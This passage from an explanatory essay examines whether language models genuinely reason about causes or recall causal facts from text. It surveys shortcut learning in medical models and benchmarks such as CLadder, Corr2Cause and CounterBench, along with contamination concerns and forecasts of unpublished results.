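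Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way. But it would miss the people who need a diagnosis most in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well in new hospitals as in the original ones, so a COVID-19 detector that relied on either might pass a test on data from other hospitals.

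A failure at a new hospital is also hard to interpret, because the cause could be a shortcut, an unsuitable cut-off or different labels. This matters less to a hospital that only wants to know whether a model will work on its own patients, under its own practices, because it can find out directly by testing the model on those patients.

Testing a model at a few hospitals provides far less variety than the theorem about robust agents requires, but the test is more informative if the hospitals differ in something the model might rely on. Nastl and Hardt cite a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its record-keeping software in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models stayed accurate if experts had first grouped the entries by what they measured,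 for example by combining all the codes for one vital sign. The new software did not change how patients' bodies worked, so the switch distinguished models that relied on the measurements from those that relied on how the software recorded them. The equivalent test for the pneumonia model would be to use it at a hospital that did not routinely give asthma patients intensive care.

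## Language models asked about interventions and altered premises

Language models learn from large amounts of text that already describes the results of many interventions. A model trained only on hospital records cannot predict what would happen to pneumonia patients with asthma if doctors sent them home, but a language model might answer correctly because researchers have written about those patients for years. If a language model answers that pushing a barometer's needle down will not bring a storm, it may have worked this out from how barometers work, or it may be repeating a textbook.

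### Causal facts in text

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models only repeat causal facts from their training text. One of their examples is that air gets colder with altitude. A researcher could infer this from measurements of height and temperature and some assumptions about how causes show up in data, whereas a language model can get it from an encyclopedia article.

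This is a way around the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observations alone leave some questions about interventions open in almost every system. The theorem concerns records of the variables themselves, but text also contains statements about what causes what. Zečević and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real correlation: countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because both go with wealth. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. Poor countries have neither. Then

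P(many laureates | high chocolate) = 0.5

P(many laureates | do(high chocolate)) = 0.25

Handing out chocolate does not change how many laureates a country has, so the second figure is the overall share of countries with many laureates. A program cannot determine which answer applies to an intervention from figures for chocolate and laureates alone, but it can if it has also read that chocolate does not produce laureates.

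Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. The conjecture would explain why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since text also contains false causal claims. Proving it would require finding the relevant facts in the training text, which they consider nearly impossible, so they tested only how often models were right.

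One test asked 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 45% correctly, and all of them correctly when the prompt included a few worked examples. It could not have learned the answers as facts from text, because the letters do not stand for anything. But the worked examples also showed the method, and Zečević and colleagues point out that a model might be copying the steps without understanding them.

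Calling a model a "parrot" overstates how much it matters that the model learned a fact from text. Most people also know that mountains are cold from reading or being told, and theoretical knowledge can come from books as well as from measurement. The editing experiments that Budding discusses suggest that a model can at least use a fact learned from text in many differently worded answers. It is harder to show that a model can combine such facts to answer a question that nobody has answered in print.

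### Experiments that other people did

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied to an earlier version of the parrot argument. They point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads it. A language model that learns by reading is therefore not limited to observational data.

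Their main experiment used five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in every round. A player had five turns to set variables and watch the effects, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible. The researchers wrote an expert program that tried each variable in turn, worked out the causal links and chose the best intervention. They then trained a transformer to copy recordings of the expert. The transformer never acted during training, and D never affected E, even indirectly, in any of the recordings.

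In the test, the transformer played rounds in which D was the strongest influence on E, and it still scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a second experiment with ten variables, five of which were relevant in each round, it correctly experimented on combinations it had never seen anyone test.

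The transformer had learned how to find out what causes what, so the experiment shows that a system trained only on other people's experiments can do more than repeat their results. But the transformer still had to intervene during the test, because observing was not enough. The experiment therefore does not show that a system can learn from text to predict the effect of an intervention nobody has tried.

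Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, one property of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the player could alter objects to find out which. The prompt contained four example games, which covered only two of the three properties. Chinchilla succeeded when the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

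The expert's recordings were unusually good data because the expert tried every variable regardless of the circumstances. People usually have reasons for what they do, and those reasons may also affect the outcome. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) considers an AI agent that learns from a shop's records, in which a shipment usually follows a payment update. If clerks update the payment only when an item is in stock, the agent will wrongly expect a shipment when it updates the payment for a sold-out item. Song and Cai prove that more records of the same kind cannot remove the error when a hidden factor like this affects both the action and the outcome.

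Text contains reports of randomised trials and many accounts of people acting for reasons. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models find causal structure in it by a version of the method of difference, which compares cases that are alike except in one circumstance to see whether the outcome changes. For a language model, the circumstances are the words so far and the outcome is the next word. In a passage about a falling barometer needle, changing "brass" to "wooden" should hardly affect what comes next, but changing "the pressure dropped" to "a child pushed it" should make "storm" less likely. On this view, language models need so much text because they need to see each word in many contexts.

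This is a plausible account of how a model could learn more than a list of sentences. But nobody assigns the wording of texts at random, so two passages that differ in one phrase usually differ in other ways too. The model also learns what makes a difference to what people *write*. If most writers believe that a useless remedy works, "recovered" will often follow the remedy's name. Pietsch accepts that the text's structure matches the world only if the training text is well chosen.

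### Questions designed to prevent recall

One way to rule out recalled facts is to ask about things that do not exist. CLadder, a test from 2023, has 10,000 questions at Pearl's three levels, as *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal model of yes-or-no variables. A program computes the answer and fits the question into a template. Some versions use invented words, so a question might read:

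> Glorp affects wug, and nothing else affects both. The probability of wug is 30% without glorp and 60% with it. If someone brings about glorp, does wug become more likely?

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports that GPT-4 originally scored 64% on CLadder. Guessing would give about 50%.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, which has more than 200,000 items and uses letters instead of words. Each item lists correlations and asks whether a causal claim follows from them. For example:

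> A is correlated with C, and B is correlated with C, but A and B are independent. There are no other variables. Does A cause C?

If A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, we can infer that both cause C, just as rain and a sprinkler on a random timer both make a road wet. If A affected B through C, or B affected A through C, or C affected both, A and B would normally be correlated. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that the models first tested on Corr2Cause, a set of such questions, did no better than guessing. These models included GPT-4. Further training on such questions helped, but not when the variables were renamed or the text was reworded.

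Another design changes one rule of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, for instance, one carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 is 82. The 5 and 6 make one nine with 2 left over, and 3 + 4 plus the carried 1 is 8. A model that answers 81 has used base-10 arithmetic. The models of 2023 did substantially worse under the changed rules.

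Arithmetic with an altered premise resembles predicting an intervention, because the model has to replace one part of a procedure and keep the rest, although nobody can intervene on a sum. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides such tasks into recognising that the premise has changed and working out what follows, and a model can fail at either step.

Vervoort and Nikolaev took their own test from the philosophy of causation, where diagrams of firing neurons are a standard tool. In plain words, one of their questions is:

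> If C fires, D fires. If D fires, E fires. If A fires, B fires, unless C fires. If B fires, E fires. C and A both fire. Does E fire, and what causes it?

Most people say that C makes E fire, by way of D. Yet E would have fired without C, because A would then have set off B. Similarly, mains power lights a lamp that has a backup battery, although the battery would light it in a power cut. A model will get such cases wrong if it counts something as a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it.

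Vervoort and Nikolaev tested GPT-4 on 25 diagrams and compared it with o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They found these models could already identify causes in cases that philosophers dispute, though they present this as a small demonstration. The diagram with the backup neuron is among the most discussed in the field, so a model might recall the answer. As the researchers note, a program could easily generate larger diagrams, and nobody would have discussed those.

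Questions about what caused a particular event do not always test predictions. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes a story in which Janet, whose job is to oil a machine, forgets to do it. Kate, from another department, notices but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The accepted answer is that Kate's inaction was also a cause, because people's judgements of cause depend partly on intentions and duties. Someone who disagreed could still correctly predict that the machine would have kept running if Kate had oiled it.

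### Scores in 2026

Recent models do very well on short, structured questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in the study but already a generation old, answered 93.5%. Chang and Geng tested GPT-5.2 on 1,360 scenarios in which a correlation suggests the wrong answer, and it answered 96.3% correctly.

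Following a change through a larger system is harder. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal models as computer programs, with meaningless four-letter names for the variables. A language model then received a whole program and had to predict the result of a change. Astorga and colleagues argue that language models struggle with such questions even when they have all the rules, because they must trace each effect through many steps. Since the prompt contained the causal model, a wrong answer shows that the language model failed to work out what followed from it. After training on these programs, language models also did better on causal questions with medical content. The training had taught them no medicine, so they had probably become better at applying the rules.

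*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested language models on open-ended questions with long chains of consequences. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Nobody can observe the right answer to most such questions, so the scores partly measure agreement with the people who designed the test.

People find questions about interventions and counterfactuals only slightly harder than questions about which causes a text describes. In *METER* (2026), they correctly answered 95.8% of questions about causes, 92.8% of those about interventions and 91.0% of those about counterfactuals. Language models had more trouble with the last two kinds, but accuracy dropped less for models trained to reason at length before answering.

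A model's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the question. Chang and Geng report that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 96.2% of interventional questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 90.2% under pressure in conversation to change its answers, and rose to 96.6% after criticism of its causal reasoning. Llama could evidently still work out or recall the answers, so its mistakes under pressure are weak evidence that it lacked causal knowledge. The mistakes matter more to someone who relies on its advice and argues with it.

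Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor remedy for wrong answers. In Chang and Geng's main experiment, GPT-5.2 corrected only 24.5% of its wrong answers when asked this, and it also abandoned some right ones. It corrected 77.6% after receiving criticism that identified the flaw in its causal reasoning, but that criticism drew on the test's own explanations and indicated that the answer was wrong. In a later comparison, equally detailed criticism without any causal terms worked about as well for GPT-5.2, so the detail may have helped more than the causal content.

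### High scores without causal reasoning

Clarke and colleagues doubt that CLadder measures causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. These included the length of the question, a few of the probabilities in it, and whether it contained words such as "increase". The random forest answered 86.8% of the questions correctly.

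The glorp question shows how this is possible, because one can answer it by checking whether the second percentage is larger than the first. This rule works for nearly all of CLadder's questions about the average effect of an intervention, including many that state up to seven probabilities. CLadder evidently has few questions about cases like the imaginary drug that Bareinboim and colleagues used to illustrate the hierarchy theorem. The rule would fail there, because the drug looked excellent in the hospital's records but would have harmed most patients.

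GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on CLadder questions with invented words, almost the same as on the rest, so it was not relying on remembered facts about the world. But invented words do not rule out earlier exposure to the test, because the templates are the same whichever words fill them, and copies of CLadder's questions have been on the internet since 2023. Clarke and colleagues found that four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training on CLadder questions. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 questions and above 94% after training on 16,000.

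The researchers also removed information that a causal calculation needs. When they deleted the background conditions and the description of what affects what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from their training data.

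The results of these deletions count less against the models than they seem to, because the models had to answer yes or no. A person who read only that wug is more common with glorp, and nothing about other causes, would also guess that glorp causes wug. Many of the stories also use everyday causes, so common sense could raise a score above chance even without any probabilities.

The results for individual types of question are also hard to explain by surface patterns alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

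| Kind of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, answering directly | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6 | 72.2 | 93.4 |

Collider bias arises when two unrelated things affect a third. Rain and a randomly timed sprinkler are unrelated, but on days when the road is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have been on if it didn't rain. CLadder's questions about collider bias can be answered from their wording alone, because the correct answer is always that one thing does not affect the other. A model that had thoroughly learned CLadder's patterns should get nearly all of them right, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

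The counterfactual questions state rules without probabilities and ask, for example, whether the road would have been wet if the sprinkler had been off. The random forest did no better than guessing on these questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.4% right when it reasoned before answering. Its success must depend on something other than the features the random forest used. This could still be a subtler pattern from the training data, but applying a memorised pattern would probably not need so much reasoning.

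Clarke and colleagues suggest that in future tests, researchers keep the question generator and its output secret or always report the score of a simple model trained on the public questions. It would also help to include many cases like the imaginary drug, in which the obvious comparison gives the wrong answer.

### Failures for other reasons

A failure on an altered task can be as misleading as a success, because the model may not have understood the unfamiliar format. To check for this in base-9 addition, *Reasoning or Reciting?* also asked models which number comes next in that base. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. If a model answers 19, it has not understood the new rule, and its wrong sums reveal little about its ability to add.

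Even irrelevant wording can change a model's answer. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same question 100 times, and it answered correctly every time. When they removed "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question about different things, it was right only 8% of the time. Asking only one version of each question would therefore give a poor idea of what the model can do, so researchers can test several wordings. This sensitivity is also evidence that the model doesn't use a stable method, since the removed word had no bearing on the calculation.

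Models may also fail because they have no opportunity to work through the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% on CLadder when it answered directly and 94.7% when it reasoned first. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) split each Corr2Cause problem into fixed smaller questions that followed a standard procedure for finding causes from correlations. This improved the results of all five models, and the improvement persisted when the variables were renamed and the problems reworded. The early failures on Corr2Cause were therefore partly failures to find or follow a procedure. The models could carry out the steps, but because the fixed questions supplied them, the results don't show whether the models would have chosen those steps themselves.

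The results on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions with abstract names, are harder to explain. Clarke and colleagues found that all the commercial models they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would give. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol did as badly as GPT-3.5 here, which is odd because it does far better on CLadder. Something about the questions, or the instruction to answer in one word, may have made all the models fail. A lack of reasoning steps cannot fully explain this, because GPT-5.6 Sol also scored at chance when it reasoned first. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%, so many of the answers can be guessed from the wording of CounterBench's questions. Testing people on the same questions, and reading the models' reasoning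 where they go wrong, would help show whether the fault lies with the models or the test.

A model may also have the relevant knowledge but not recognise that it applies. This may have happened when language models failed to find the law of gravity in planetary data. Telling them that the numbers were forces would have tested this explanation.

### Predicting results that did not exist yet

The most direct way to rule out recall is to ask a model about experiments whose results appeared after its training. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) did this with AI research. GPT-5 read descriptions of experiments in newly released papers, before search engines had indexed them, and predicted the scores that AI systems would get. Across 79 results, its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average, and its predictions correlated at 0.74 with the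 real scores.

GPT-5 cannot have memorised these results, but it may have relied on knowing that some tests are easier than others and that some kinds of system usually score higher. Someone who knew only this could predict many scores fairly well without knowing what would happen if a researcher changed one part of a system.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to testing predictions about the effect of a change. A model reads a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, and predicts which will work better. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, whose knowledge ends in December 2023, on such comparisons and tested it on results from 2024 or later. The trained model did as well as GPT-5 or better. It might have learned why some ideas work, or only which kinds of idea tend to win. Testing it on pairs in which the kind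 of idea that usually wins lost would help show which it had learned.

*Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six data sets, three of them from experiments first published after the models' training. Given 100 examples, the language models made predictions with an R² of 0.76 to 0.90. The best conventional programs, which fit patterns to the numbers, scored 0.83 to 0.85. Memorised data is an unlikely explanation for the language models' results, but the results are little evidence of causal knowledge, because the conventional programs did about as well without any information about what the variables meant.

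Scores on a recently published test can still be hard to interpret. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) contains 254 puzzles posted in May and June 2026, but notes that a lower score on new puzzles could mean either that a model had seen the old ones or that the new ones are harder. Comparing several models on the same puzzles would help distinguish these explanations. If both a model trained on text from those months and one that was not did worse on the new puzzles, the puzzles were probably harder.

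The language model CellGemma chose compounds for raising a protein on cancer cells, and laboratories then carried out the interventions, which made this a better test of causal prediction. An even harder test would use experiments whose results surprised experts, as those of the encainide and flecainide trial did in 1991. A model that repeated the medical literature from before that trial would have made the same mistake as the doctors.
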